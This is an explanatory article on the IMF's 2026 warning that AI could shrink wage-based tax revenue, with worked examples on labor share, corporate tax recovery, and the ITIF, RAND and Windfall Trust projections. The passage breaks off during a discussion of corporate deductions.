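# The IMF's warning that AI will cost AI-using countries tax revenue that corporate tax cannot fully recover

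## The IMF's warning and the tax terms it uses

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member countries in difficulty and monitors the world economy, warned in October 2026 that artificial intelligence could shrink the income that governments tax. Most governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on pay. When companies use AI for work that employees used to do, some of the money they spent on wages becomes profit, either for them or for the company selling the AI. Governments generally collect less tax on a dollar of profit than on a dollar of wages, so tax revenue can fall even while the economy grows.

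A higher tax on company profits would probably recover only part of the lost revenue, because owners of capital can defer or deduct much of their income and move it across borders, which most employees cannot do with their salaries. AI-using countries, which mainly buy AI services from foreign suppliers and host few AI producers, would recover the least. If a law firm in Lima replaces two clerks with a subscription from a company in California, Peru loses the tax on two salaries and cannot apply its corporate tax to most of the profit from the subscription.

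These claims are not equally well supported. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, herself made the claim about a shrinking tax base in writing. The claim about AI-using countries comes from a scenario exercise that the IMF ran in December 2025. The claim that corporate tax would recover only part of the loss is expert judgment about how such taxes work. Georgieva's October text gives no figure for the loss or for the share that corporate tax could recover.

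### What the IMF said in October 2026

Georgieva raised the subject on Monday, 12 October, in her first appearance at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. She called the change "a slow-moving tsunami", according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026), and warned that AI risks tilting the economy toward capital and away from labor. Capital here means the owners of companies, machines, software and property, and labor means the people who work for pay.

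The written version appeared on the IMF's blog three days later. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) told governments to review their medium-term budget plans with AI in mind. She wrote that AI may raise growth but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". Countries will also need room in their budgets to pay for infrastructure and skills and to cushion the most vulnerable, she added, while their debts are already high.

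That passage is conditional, and it is a short part of a long piece that deals mostly with financial stability, cyberattacks and the adoption of AI. Georgieva wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market", though she cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. By the IMF's count, roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed, and about 60 percent in advanced economies. Exposure is a loose measure of whether AI could take over or assist with a good part of the tasks in a job, and a person in an exposed job may end up better paid.

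She estimated that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would make the world economy about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. A government could collect less tax from wages and still collect more in total if it could tax enough of that extra output. That depends on where the profits arise and how the country taxes them.

The blog's brief advice on taxes is that tax systems should neither excessively favor nor excessively impede automation. Mann (2026), in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*, reported in early November that the IMF proposes no AI tax and wants existing tax systems to adapt.

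Georgieva's words carry the authority of the Fund's management but are not a position of its Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. Research by IMF staff has a different standing again. According to the front matter of the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the staff's twice-yearly survey of the world economy, the directors discussed the October edition on 28 September and offered comments, but the views in it are the staff's and not necessarily those of the directors or their governments. When a finance minister hears that "the IMF" has warned about AI and taxes, the warning came from its head and does not imply that the minister's own representative on the Board has endorsed it.

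The Fund also published a good deal of tax research that month, most of it on ordinary taxes. The *Fiscal Monitor*, its report on public finances, appeared during the meetings, and the IMF (2026) summarized it as a warning of rising debt, higher interest rates and persistent pressure to spend. A week earlier, the Reuters article *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue* (Lawder, 2026) reported the Fund's findings on consumption taxes, employment taxes and how companies write off investments. None of the findings it reported concerned AI.

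Chapter 3 of the *World Economic Outlook* comes closer to supporting the idea that corporate tax can recover only part of the lost revenue. It studies how one country's corporate tax affects others, and Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates* lists the main channels as profit shifting, the relocation of investment and transfers of knowledge. Profit shifting means recording profit in a low-tax country when the activity that produced it took place elsewhere. If multinational companies respond to a higher tax rate by shifting more profit abroad, the tax brings in less than the new rate multiplied by their current profits. The chapter supports partial recovery only by analogy, because it covers corporate taxation in general and does not estimate how AI would affect revenue.

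The figures for an AI-driven revenue loss that circulated in Bangkok are the Windfall Trust's, not the IMF's. The Trust is a non-profit organization that works on how to share the gains from AI. Its founder and chief executive, Adrian Brown, presented the figures at a session on taxation in the AI era, part of the meetings' New Economy Forum. *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026), from the Thai business outlet Bangkokbiznews, reports that the Trust assumed AI displaces about 30 percent of workers within ten years in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Government revenue then falls by 3 to 4 percent in the model, or by about 8 percent if income and profits can also move abroad. Extra welfare spending brings the total strain on budgets into double digits.

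For a government that collects $100 billion a year, this means losing $3 billion to $4 billion in the milder case and about $8 billion in the harsher one. Half or more of the larger loss comes from money leaving the country, which is the mechanism that should worry AI-using countries most. But all these estimates depend on the 30 percent figure, which is an assumption in Brown's model, not a prediction.

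The same session covered special levies on computing power, energy and AI subscriptions. That they were debated at the annual meetings does not mean the IMF proposed them.

### Where the warning came from

IMF staff had by then worked on the problem for more than two years. In June 2024 they published a note on fiscal policy and generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. They worried that generative AI would affect office work as earlier machines had affected factory work, that labor's share of national income would fall further, and that dominant firms would gain market power. *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), Global Issues' reprint of the blog that accompanied the note, reports that the tax burden on capital income had steadily declined in advanced economies since the 1980s while the burden on labor income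 had climbed. The staff wanted governments to reverse this trend to protect the tax base and offset rising wealth inequality.

Corporate tax was prominent in that plan. The staff wrote that strengthening it "could help" and pointed to the global minimum tax on multinational companies as a step in that direction. The Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF* reports that the note also suggested higher personal taxes on interest, dividends and capital gains, taxes on excess profits, and a levy on the carbon emissions that AI causes. The note advised against taxing investment in AI because the staff thought such taxes would be hard to operate and likely to slow productivity growth. But the staff also objected to corporate tax breaks that encourage companies to replace workers quickly. Georgieva's 2026 statement about neither favoring nor impeding automation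 is consistent with this position.

In 2024, IMF staff recommended higher taxes on profits. An argument now attributed to the IMF holds that these will not be enough. The two positions are consistent, since a tax can be worth raising and still leave a revenue gap, but the emphasis has moved from what governments should tax to how much revenue they can expect.

Part of the reason is a workshop the IMF held in Washington on 10 and 11 December 2025. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) described it in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in April as IMF Note 2026/002. The economist Anton Korinek co-organized the workshop, and the Windfall Trust helped design its central exercise. About 50 people took part, including staff from Google DeepMind, the RAND Corporation and the Federal Reserve Board, according to InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану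 загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a July Bloomberg story.

In a scenario exercise, the organizers describe a possible future and the participants work out its effects on growth, jobs, budgets and banks. The method is good at finding problems that a model built on past data would miss, because such a model can only reproduce past relationships. Unlike a forecast, the exercise does not estimate how likely the described future is, and its figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

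The participants saw the automation of office work as the main danger. White-collar employees pay a large part of the personal income tax in many countries, so if many of them lose their jobs, governments collect less revenue while spending more on the unemployed. InternetUA also relays Bloomberg's comparison with early nineteenth-century Britain, when productivity rose fast but most people's incomes hardly moved, a period historians call Engels' pause. According to InternetUA, the IMF believes the countries most at risk are those that use AI without developing it, meaning most of the world apart from the United States and China.

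To make up the lost revenue, the experts named higher taxes on wealth and luxury goods, higher taxes on consumption, a revision of corporate taxation, and separate taxes on the use of AI or on computing power. They would have had little need for the other taxes if they had expected corporate tax to cover the whole loss. This is probably the closest the exercise comes to the claim that corporate tax can recover only part of the loss, but it is an inference from the length of the list and doesn't show what percentage could be recovered.

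The exercise calls for some caution. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given point about tax bases came from a central banker, a tax specialist or an employee of an AI company. The notes series carries a disclaimer that its contents are the authors' views. The Windfall Trust was involved in the exercise and later supplied the revenue figures in Bangkok, so the exercise and the figures do not independently confirm each other.

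Not all the participants were alarmed. The IMF note records three limits on AI's near-term economic effects. Shortages of electricity and data centers, and work that must be done in person, can hold back productivity even while the best AI systems improve rapidly. The effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes out of a job and how much expertise the remaining tasks require, so wages could rise in some occupations and fall in others. Market structure also helps determine how much of the gain a few large firms can keep. The limits on productivity delay the tax problem, but market structure could eventually make it worse.

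### Labor income, capital income and the labor share

The argument uses several terms from public finance, and a bakery can illustrate most of them. Suppose the bakery sells $500,000 of bread a year, before tax, and spends $200,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies. The remaining $300,000 is the value the bakery adds. Of this, $200,000 goes to the staff, $20,000 to the bank as loan interest, and $80,000 to the owner as profit.

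The $200,000 is labor income, which is what people earn from their own work. It includes wages, salaries and a self-employed plumber's earnings, even if they appear as business profit on the tax form. The interest and the profit, $100,000 together, are capital income, which is what people receive because they own something. Dividends, rent on a flat and gains from selling shares are also capital income.

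The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers. In the bakery it is $200,000 out of $300,000, or two thirds. For whole countries it is between 50 and 70 percent, according to the Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. If the owner bought a machine that let the bakery make the same bread with fewer staff, the labor share would fall as long as the total wage bill went down, even if the remaining staff got raises. When economists say the labor share is falling, they mean this kind of change across an entire economy.

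A tax base is the amount of income, spending or wealth to which a tax applies. Georgieva uses "erosion" to mean a shrinking tax base, which reduces revenue even when the tax rate stays the same. The base of a tax on wages is the wage bill, so when the bakery's wage bill drops from $200,000 to $150,000, a 10 percent tax on it raises $15,000 instead of $20,000.

Labor income is the main source of tax revenue in advanced economies, supplemented by taxes on consumption, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. The Windfall Trust puts taxes on labor at nearly half of government revenue in developed countries. Brown said in Bangkok that taxes on capital bring in about 15 percent on average across the OECD, Bangkokbiznews reported.

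### The main taxes

Governments tax pay in two ways. One is a payroll tax, which applies only to wages and usually finances pensions, health care or unemployment insurance. If a shop assistant at the bakery earns $2,000 a month, the employer might pay another $200 into the social insurance fund and withhold $140 from the assistant's pay for the same fund. The tax does not apply to the owner's profit.

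A personal income tax applies to a person's income over the year, after allowances. If the first $12,000 is tax-free and the rate above it is 20 percent, the assistant, with $24,000 in wages and $1,000 in interest on savings, owes 20 percent of $13,000, or $2,600. Most of this is tax on labor, but a little is tax on capital, because the interest is taxed too. Since the tax covers both kinds of income, a government that loses wage tax may recover some of it when company owners receive dividends, as long as those owners live in the country.

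The corporate income tax applies to a company's profit, which is its revenue minus deductible costs. The bakery can deduct wages, flour and loan interest, and could also deduct a subscription to an AI service. At a rate of 25 percent, it owes $20,000 in tax on its $80,000 profit.

That 25 percent is the statutory rate, the rate set by law. The effective rate is the tax actually paid as a share of income, and it is often lower. If the law gave the bakery an extra $32,000 deduction for buying new equipment, it would pay 25 percent of only $48,000, which is $12,000. On a profit of $80,000, that is an effective rate of 15 percent. The global minimum tax that IMF staff praised in 2024 uses an effective rate of this kind. Global Issues notes that more than 140 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum for multinational companies. A government can therefore collect more corporate tax by raising the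 statutory rate or cutting deductions, and comparing countries by statutory rates alone can be misleading.

A value-added tax, or VAT, is a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production, with credit for the tax they paid on their own purchases. With VAT at 10 percent, the bakery adds $50,000 to its customers' bills over the year. It subtracts the $20,000 in VAT it paid its suppliers and sends the remaining $30,000 to the government. The suppliers send the rest. Customers bear the full $50,000 through the price of bread. If businesses don't get full credit, Lawder reports from the *Fiscal Monitor*, VAT becomes a hidden tax on production, with costs that build up along the supply chain.

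### Economic rent

Economic rent is profit above the return needed to make an investment worthwhile. The owner of the only kiosk at a busy station might earn $50,000 a year but be willing to run it for $30,000. The extra $20,000 is economic rent. The owner would keep the kiosk open even if the government took part of that $20,000. Economists like to tax rents because the tax raises money without changing what people do. An AI company whose customers have nowhere comparable to go may also earn economic rent, on a far larger scale.

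An ordinary corporate tax falls on the normal return as well as on rent, which can deter investment. Suppose the bakery's owner wants a return of at least 5 percent and considers a $10,000 oven that lasts one year and brings in $10,500. If the bakery deducts the cost at the end of the year, it pays 25 percent tax on the $500 gain, or $125. That leaves a return of 3.75 percent, so the owner decides against the oven. Typical corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent on average, according to the *Fiscal Monitor* findings that Lawder lists, partly because companies cannot fully recover their investment costs for tax purposes.

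If the bakery can deduct the full price of the oven immediately, the tax no longer discourages the purchase. The bakery subtracts the $10,000 from its other profits on the day it buys the oven and saves $2,500 in tax, so the owner has put in only $7,500. A year later the government takes a quarter of the $10,500 and leaves $7,875. That is a 5 percent return on $7,500, which is what the owner wanted.

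If the oven instead brings in $13,000, that is $2,500 more than the owner needed, and this excess is the rent. The government collects $3,250. It gave up $2,500 a year earlier, worth $2,625 with interest at 5 percent, so its net gain is $625, a quarter of the rent. A corporate tax of this type falls only on the rent and leaves the normal return untaxed.

According to Lawder, the *Fiscal Monitor* estimates that such a reform could increase the long-run stock of capital by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income developing ones, and raise output by 2.1 to 2.7 percent. Hebous and Klemm (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, proposing that governments tax the rents of the digital era rather than impose a separate tax on AI.

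## How a shift from wages to profits lowers tax revenue

### Why governments tax labor income more heavily

Wages are easy to tax because employers report them and withhold the tax before paying employees, who can rarely move abroad just to lower their taxes. Owners of capital can reduce or delay their taxes by investing in another country, waiting years to sell an asset that has gained value, or holding it in a tax-exempt account. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, economists tend to turn to taxes on labor when revenue falls short because they regard labor as less mobile than capital. Many countries also finance pensions and health care from payroll taxes, and keep taxes on profits low to attract investment.

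Most OECD countries tax labor income significantly more heavily than capital income, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in the Windfall Trust paper *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. In the United States, the top income tax rate on labor is 37 percent. The rate on corporate profit is 21 percent and the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

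These rates exaggerate the difference in some cases, because the corporate tax and the capital gains tax can fall on the same money. Suppose a US company stops paying $100 in wages to an employee in the top bracket and keeps the $100 as profit. The government loses $37 in income tax, plus some payroll tax, and collects $21 in corporate tax. The remaining $79 makes the company's shares more valuable. If a shareholder in the top bracket sells immediately, the government collects another $18.80, for a total of $39.80, slightly more than the income tax it lost. But shareholders often wait years to sell, and Axios notes that much of the country's capital is in tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments. The government may collect little beyond the $21 on shares held there.

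The US government also gets far more of its revenue from taxing wages than from taxing corporate profits. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Individual income taxes bring in about 49 percent of federal tax revenue and payroll taxes about 36 percent, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026).

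People also pay individual income tax on dividends and capital gains, so analysts have to estimate how much of it comes from work. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026) puts labor's share of federal revenue at about two thirds, and Brookings' *Future tax policy* at about three quarters.

Income tax provides a smaller share of total tax revenue in Canada (about 46 percent) and France (52.4 percent) than in the United States, according to Windfall Trust figures cited by Bloomberg Government. The French figure is plausible only if it includes the social security contributions that France charges on pay. Both shares are close to the Trust's figure of nearly half for developed countries. The US figure is higher partly because the federal government has no VAT, as Brookings notes. A country with a broad VAT depends less directly on wages, although people who lose their pay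 also buy less and so pay less VAT.

### The revenue formula

A simple formula shows how moving income from labor to capital affects revenue:

revenue = (labor tax rate × labor income) + (capital tax rate × capital income)

The rates here are effective rates, not statutory ones.

Suppose a country has a total income of 100, of which 55 goes to labor and 45 to capital. The government collects 30 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income. This two-to-one ratio of tax rates is realistic for at least the United States. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), the full RAND report behind the brief, estimates that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

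The government in this country collects 16.50 from labor and 6.75 from capital, or 23.25 in all. If companies use AI to do work for which they used to pay 5 in wages, and keep the savings as profit, labor income and capital income both become 50. The government then collects 15.00 from labor and 7.50 from capital, or 22.50 in all. It loses 0.75, or about 3.2 percent of its revenue, even though the country's total income has not changed.

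The loss equals the income that moved (5) multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates (15 percentage points). If the government taxed both kinds of income at the same effective rate, a shift between them would not reduce its revenue. A country that taxes labor at 40 percent and capital at 10 percent would lose twice as much from the same shift.

The example assumes that all lost wages become profit that the same government can tax. But some of that money may go to a foreign AI supplier, and Ieong and colleagues add that some of AI's benefits may reach consumers as lower prices or free services, which no income tax captures. If labor income falls to 50 and capital income stays at 45, revenue drops to 21.75, a loss of 1.50 instead of 0.75.

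The formula also covers only taxes on income. According to Transformer, the tax scholar Bogenschneider of Texas A&M University warns that governments would also lose sales tax, VAT and property tax if AI replaced people who pay them. A full account would include governments' extra spending on the unemployed.

### How much growth makes up the loss

With a labor share of 50 percent, the government collects 22.50 from every 100 of income. Total income has to grow by about 3.3 percent, to 103.33, for the government to collect 23.25 again (103.33 × 0.225 = 23.25). Labor income is then 51.67, still less than the original 55.

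The required growth rises with the size of the shift:

| Labor share (percent) | Revenue from an income of 100 | Growth needed to collect 23.25 again |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 23.25 | none |
| 50 | 22.50 | 3.3 percent |
| 45 | 21.75 | 6.9 percent |
| 40 | 21.00 | 10.7 percent |
| 30 | 19.50 | 19.2 percent |

An economy growing by 2 percent a year would grow by 3.3 percent in about 20 months, bringing tax revenue back to its earlier level. But if the economy would have grown that fast without AI, the government still collects 3.2 percent less every year than it would have with the old labor share. Judging whether AI helps or hurts the budget therefore means counting only the growth that AI adds.

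Georgieva estimates that AI could leave the world economy about 5 percent larger after a decade. If the imaginary country grew by that extra 5 percent, its labor share could fall from 55 to about 47.6 percent before the government collected less revenue than it would have without AI. That margin is fairly wide, but it shrinks if some of the extra income escapes taxation or if displaced workers need public support.

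### The objection from economic growth

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 that the tax base may be in little danger if growth can make up for a fall in the labor share. It built a simple model to estimate how far the US labor share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped.

The model starts from 2023 (Year 0), when the labor share was 57 percent and revenue was roughly $4.7 trillion. ITIF assumes the economy keeps growing at its average rate for 2004 to 2024. It also assumes total revenue would stay at its average share of the economy if the labor share did not change, and that labor income is taxed at an average rate of 17 percent. For each later year, ITIF lowers the labor share one percentage point at a time and subtracts the lost labor tax, until revenue is below the Year 0 level.

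If the labor share stayed the same, revenue would rise to about $4.9 trillion in Year 1. To cancel that increase, the labor share would have to drop to roughly 52 percent that year. To hold revenue at its starting level after that, the share would have to fall to about 47 percent in Year 2 and keep falling, to roughly 21 percent by Year 10. If it fell to 52 percent and stayed there, growth would bring revenue back above its starting level by Year 2.

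ITIF considers such a collapse close to implausible. It says the US labor share has declined by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over the last 73 years and mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, a period that included the arrival of computers and the internet. ITIF expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as earlier generations did. It wants governments to help them retrain, and warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research.

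The model pessimistically subtracts the tax on lost wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them. If the government taxed those profits at all, the labor share would have to fall further before revenue dropped below the Year 0 level.

ITIF's benchmark is harder to defend. ITIF counts the tax base as eroded only when revenue falls below the amount collected in Year 0, so a government could lose all the revenue that ten years of growth would have brought and its tax base would still not count as eroded. ITIF's growth figures imply revenue of a little over $7 trillion by Year 10 with a steady labor share. With a labor share of 21 percent, the government would still collect about $4.7 trillion. Pensions, health care and public salaries cost more as prices and wages rise, so a government that collected the same dollar amount each year for ten years would have to cut services or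 borrow heavily.

The model also appears to count inflation as growth. Its results imply that the economy grows by roughly 4.5 percent a year, while US growth after inflation has averaged about 2 percent over the past two decades. With 2 percent growth in the same calculation, the labor share would have to fall to just under 40 percent by Year 10, rather than 21 percent, before revenue, adjusted for inflation, fell below its starting level. That would still be an enormous change by historical standards, so ITIF still has reason to doubt that revenue would fall outright, but the margin is much smaller than its headline number suggests.

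If the labor share fell by a smaller amount, such as five points, and stayed there, ITIF's own tax rates imply that the government would collect about 5 percent less every year than with a steady labor share. Taxing the new profits at half the labor rate would cut the loss to about 2.5 percent. Neither loss would destroy the tax base, but either one, repeated every year, would force most finance ministers to change their plans.

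The average tax rate of 17 percent may also be too low for the jobs at risk. RAND expects AI to hit highly paid workers hardest, including lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. A government that taxes high incomes at higher rates loses more when a lawyer's $200,000 salary disappears than when four $50,000 salaries do. Progressive taxation can also raise revenue if AI increases the incomes of people who are already well paid, because more of their income then falls into the higher brackets. According to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, greater inequality would raise US federal revenue for this reason, and job losses might have no automatic effect on the budget beyond the effects of changes in productivity and income distribution. The column adds that job losses would pressure politicians to spend more on the people affected.

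In appealing to history, ITIF assumes that AI will affect work roughly as earlier technologies did. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models three scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points, and by 2030 the economy grows less than half a point faster than it otherwise would. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent. A drop that large within a few years is far outside the range that ITIF treats as realistic.

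But in the extreme scenario the economy also grows by 15 percent a year. With the imaginary country's tax rates, if the labor share fell from 60 to 45 percent, the economy would have to grow by about 10.3 percent to restore revenue. At 15 percent a year, that would take less than nine months. The scenario therefore contradicts ITIF on the labor share but supports it on revenue, provided the country gets the growth and can tax it. The country might also need to spend more, since nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed.

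Tax revenue would fall most if the labor share dropped sharply while the economy grew little. This could happen if AI were only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced, because companies would still switch but the economy would gain little. It could also happen in a country where companies adopt AI quickly but the profits go to other countries.

More detailed projections for the United States mostly support ITIF's view that AI would increase revenue, but they give more weight to the shift toward capital. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026), a study from the Budget Lab at Yale, projects that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. *Even an AI-sparked economic miracle will not save the federal budget* (Riedl, 2026) calculates that an extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would add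 $143 billion to revenue in 2028 and $834 billion by 2036. According to both papers, the gains would be smaller if more of the new income went to capital.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, also consider spending. They estimate that an exceptional rise in productivity could reduce the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that AI's side effects could offset more than half of this reduction. These side effects include the shift from labor to capital, higher interest rates, payments to displaced workers, and the cost of pensions and health care if people live longer.

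All three projections are for a country that hosts many of the leading AI companies and can tax their profits. An AI-using country might see a similar fall in wages but much less growth in taxable profits to offset it.

### RAND's four scenarios

RAND's brief of November 2026 considers the case in which AI replaces workers on a large scale. It estimates that AI could take over 10 to 15 percent of Americans' working hours within 15 years. The effect on federal revenue then depends on whether the displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI suppliers charge monopoly prices or sell at close to cost. These two uncertainties give four scenarios.

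According to Price and Suresh, the researchers estimated income tax, payroll tax and corporate tax receipts for a transitional scenario in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and a hypothetical one in which it displaces all human labor. The transitional scenario is more useful for budget planning. Full displacement is an extreme case that shows how much of the present tax system depends on people having jobs.

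If AI suppliers have monopoly power, most of what companies save on wages becomes business profit. Corporate tax receipts rise, but not by enough to offset the fall in taxes on labor unless the government raises corporate tax rates significantly. Much of the revenue loss occurs because highly paid jobs disappear.

If companies can buy highly capable AI at or near the cost of running it, there may be little profit to tax. New competitors could undercut existing firms by selling AI-produced goods and services at very low margins. Prices would fall, and revenue from corporate tax could fall along with revenue from taxes on wages. Cheap AI is good for consumers, but it leaves governments less money income to tax.

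The damage to the budget is much smaller if displaced workers find new jobs with similar pay, though the improvement is not immediate. Even then, Price and Suresh compare the budget shock to a recession, since people earn less and pay less tax while they look for work. They suggest that if displaced workers do not find new jobs, the government may need to pay some form of universal income or other transfer, which would require new funding just as revenue from wage taxes was falling.

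The imaginary country can show how the two uncertainties interact. The following numbers are not RAND's. They show revenue after AI takes over work that used to pay 5 in wages, starting from revenue of 23.25:

| | AI suppliers charge monopoly prices | AI sells at close to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find no new jobs | 22.50 | 21.75 |
| Displaced workers find new jobs at the same pay | 24.00 | 23.25 |

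In this example, re-employment adds 1.50 to revenue at either AI price, while the pricing of AI changes revenue by 0.75. When workers find new jobs and AI suppliers charge monopoly prices, revenue is higher than before because the country has kept its wages and gained extra profits. The table leaves out the transition and assumes that cheap AI does not reduce existing companies' profits. If it does, as RAND thinks it could, the numbers in the right-hand column would be lower.

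The column for cheap AI also looks worse than it is, because lower prices make the government's own purchases cheaper. If companies sell the same goods for 5 percent less, revenue of 21.75 buys about as much as 22.90 did before. But the government must still repay the same number of dollars on its debt out of smaller receipts. Price and Suresh warn that federal revenue could decline in this way even if real output remained stable, and they recommend that the authorities be ready to prevent a deflationary spiral, in which falling prices and falling demand reinforce each other.

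Ieong and colleagues ran a comparable exercise for an average OECD country. Across their six scenarios, total tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. With support for displaced workers included, the net fiscal loss reaches 28 percent in the worst case, even though they assume relatively modest spending. They say their results are not predictions, and they offer a simulator where users can enter their own assumptions.

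The losses of 3 to 8 percent that the Windfall Trust's founder presented in Bangkok fall within this range. The same organization's estimates run from no loss to 15 percent, depending on what it assumes about displacement, prices and the location of profits. The US projections are more favorable mainly because they start from faster growth, whereas RAND starts from displacement.

### The labor share and employment in 2026

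The US labor share fell to 54.1 percent of nonfarm business output in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began recording it in 1947, according to Altiorem's *Modeling ghost GDP*. This figure may not be comparable with ITIF's 57 percent for 2023, because the two may not cover the same part of the economy.

The labor share has fallen, as one would expect from the IMF's argument, but the decline started long before companies could buy generative AI. By ITIF's measure, the labor share was already at the bottom of its postwar range in 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release. Economists have attributed the earlier decline to trade with low-wage countries, weaker trade unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of very profitable firms. Any of these may still be lowering the labor share.

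AI may also lower the labor share without replacing anyone. Companies that sell chips, electricity and computing power to AI developers can earn much larger profits during an investment boom. Capital income then grows faster than labor income, so the labor share falls even though no employee has lost a job or taken a pay cut. In this case tax revenue rises, because the government taxes the new profits and loses no revenue from wages.

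A falling labor share also doesn't show that wages are falling. If output per worker rises by 3 percent and pay by 2 percent, the labor share falls while employees earn more and pay more tax. Revenue from wages can therefore rise even when the labor share is at a record low. Total wages and the tax governments collect on them would show whether the tax base is shrinking.

Layoff announcements give more direct evidence that employers connect job losses with AI. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for roughly 55,000 of them, according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, they cited AI more than any other reason, for about a fifth of announced cuts. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles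 unnecessary.

These counts rely on the reasons companies give for their cuts. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are weak, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. The United States has about 158.4 million employed people, according to Altiorem, so the 55,000 cuts of 2025 amount to only about one worker in 2,900. The counts also leave out the people other companies hired in the same months.

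It also leaves out slower hiring, which may matter more. If a law firm stops recruiting junior staff and gives their work to AI, it announces no layoffs, and employment falls only as older colleagues leave. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues that AI is disproportionately affecting entry-level workers. This would reduce revenue slowly at first, since junior employees pay relatively little tax. The larger loss would come years later, if fewer of them reached the salaries that bring in the most tax.

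For white-collar work as a whole, the evidence is mixed. The cuts that companies attributed to AI in 2025 included office jobs in customer support, human resources and management. Yet Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, told Bloomberg Government in May that AI had so far made employees more productive rather than replaced them. In October, Georgieva still saw no apparent effect on the job market.

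It is also uncertain whether displaced workers will move into new occupations, as ITIF predicts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades while the creation of new kinds of work has not always kept pace. People who do find work may earn less. The Congressional Budget Office said in a 2024 report, described by Bloomberg Government, that tax revenue could fall if AI displaced employees permanently or pushed them into lower-paid jobs, but that new tasks and jobs might offset the loss.

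Comparing companies that adopted AI early with similar companies that did not would provide better evidence. If total wages fell and profits rose at the early adopters, and the workers who left did not find equally well-paid jobs elsewhere, interest rates or a general slowdown would be much less likely explanations. The national labor share cannot isolate AI's effect because it also reflects everything else that affected wages and profits in the same quarter.

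## Why a higher corporate tax recovers only part of the loss

A government that loses wage tax revenue because of AI can try to recover it by taxing profits more heavily. The amount it recovers depends on what share of each extra dollar of profit is taxable, and on how much profit companies move or postpone when the rate goes up.

### From a dollar of profit to a tax payment

Suppose a US insurance company uses AI to handle claims, and the wages it saves add $100 million to its operating profit for the year. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the government would collect $21 million if the company had nothing to deduct.

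But the company borrowed to pay for the project and owes $10 million in interest. It also spent $40 million on servers and software that will last four years. Its accounts count $10 million of that cost each year, and this year's $10 million has already been subtracted from the $100 million. Tax rules let the company deduct all $40 million immediately, which lowers its taxable income by another $30 million. It then subtracts $20 million of losses from earlier years. Finally, it pays $15 million in license fees to a subsidiary that owns the rights to the software and is based in a low-tax country.

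| Step | Profit still taxable ($ million) | Tax at 21 percent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra operating profit | 100 | 21.00 |
| After interest | 90 | 18.90 |
| After the immediate write-off | 60 | 12.60 |
| After past losses | 40 | 8.40 |
| After the payment to the foreign subsidiary | 25 | 5.25 |

The company pays an effective rate of just over 5 percent. Few companies could use all these deductions so fully in one year, but each one reduces the revenue from a rate increase. Raising the rate by one percentage point would bring in $250,000 from this company, compared with $1 million if all its operating profit were taxable.

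The write-off only delays $6.3 million of the missing $15.75 million in tax, because the company has used up deductions that it would otherwise have claimed over the next three years. The lender may owe tax on the interest, unless the lender is abroad or exempt.

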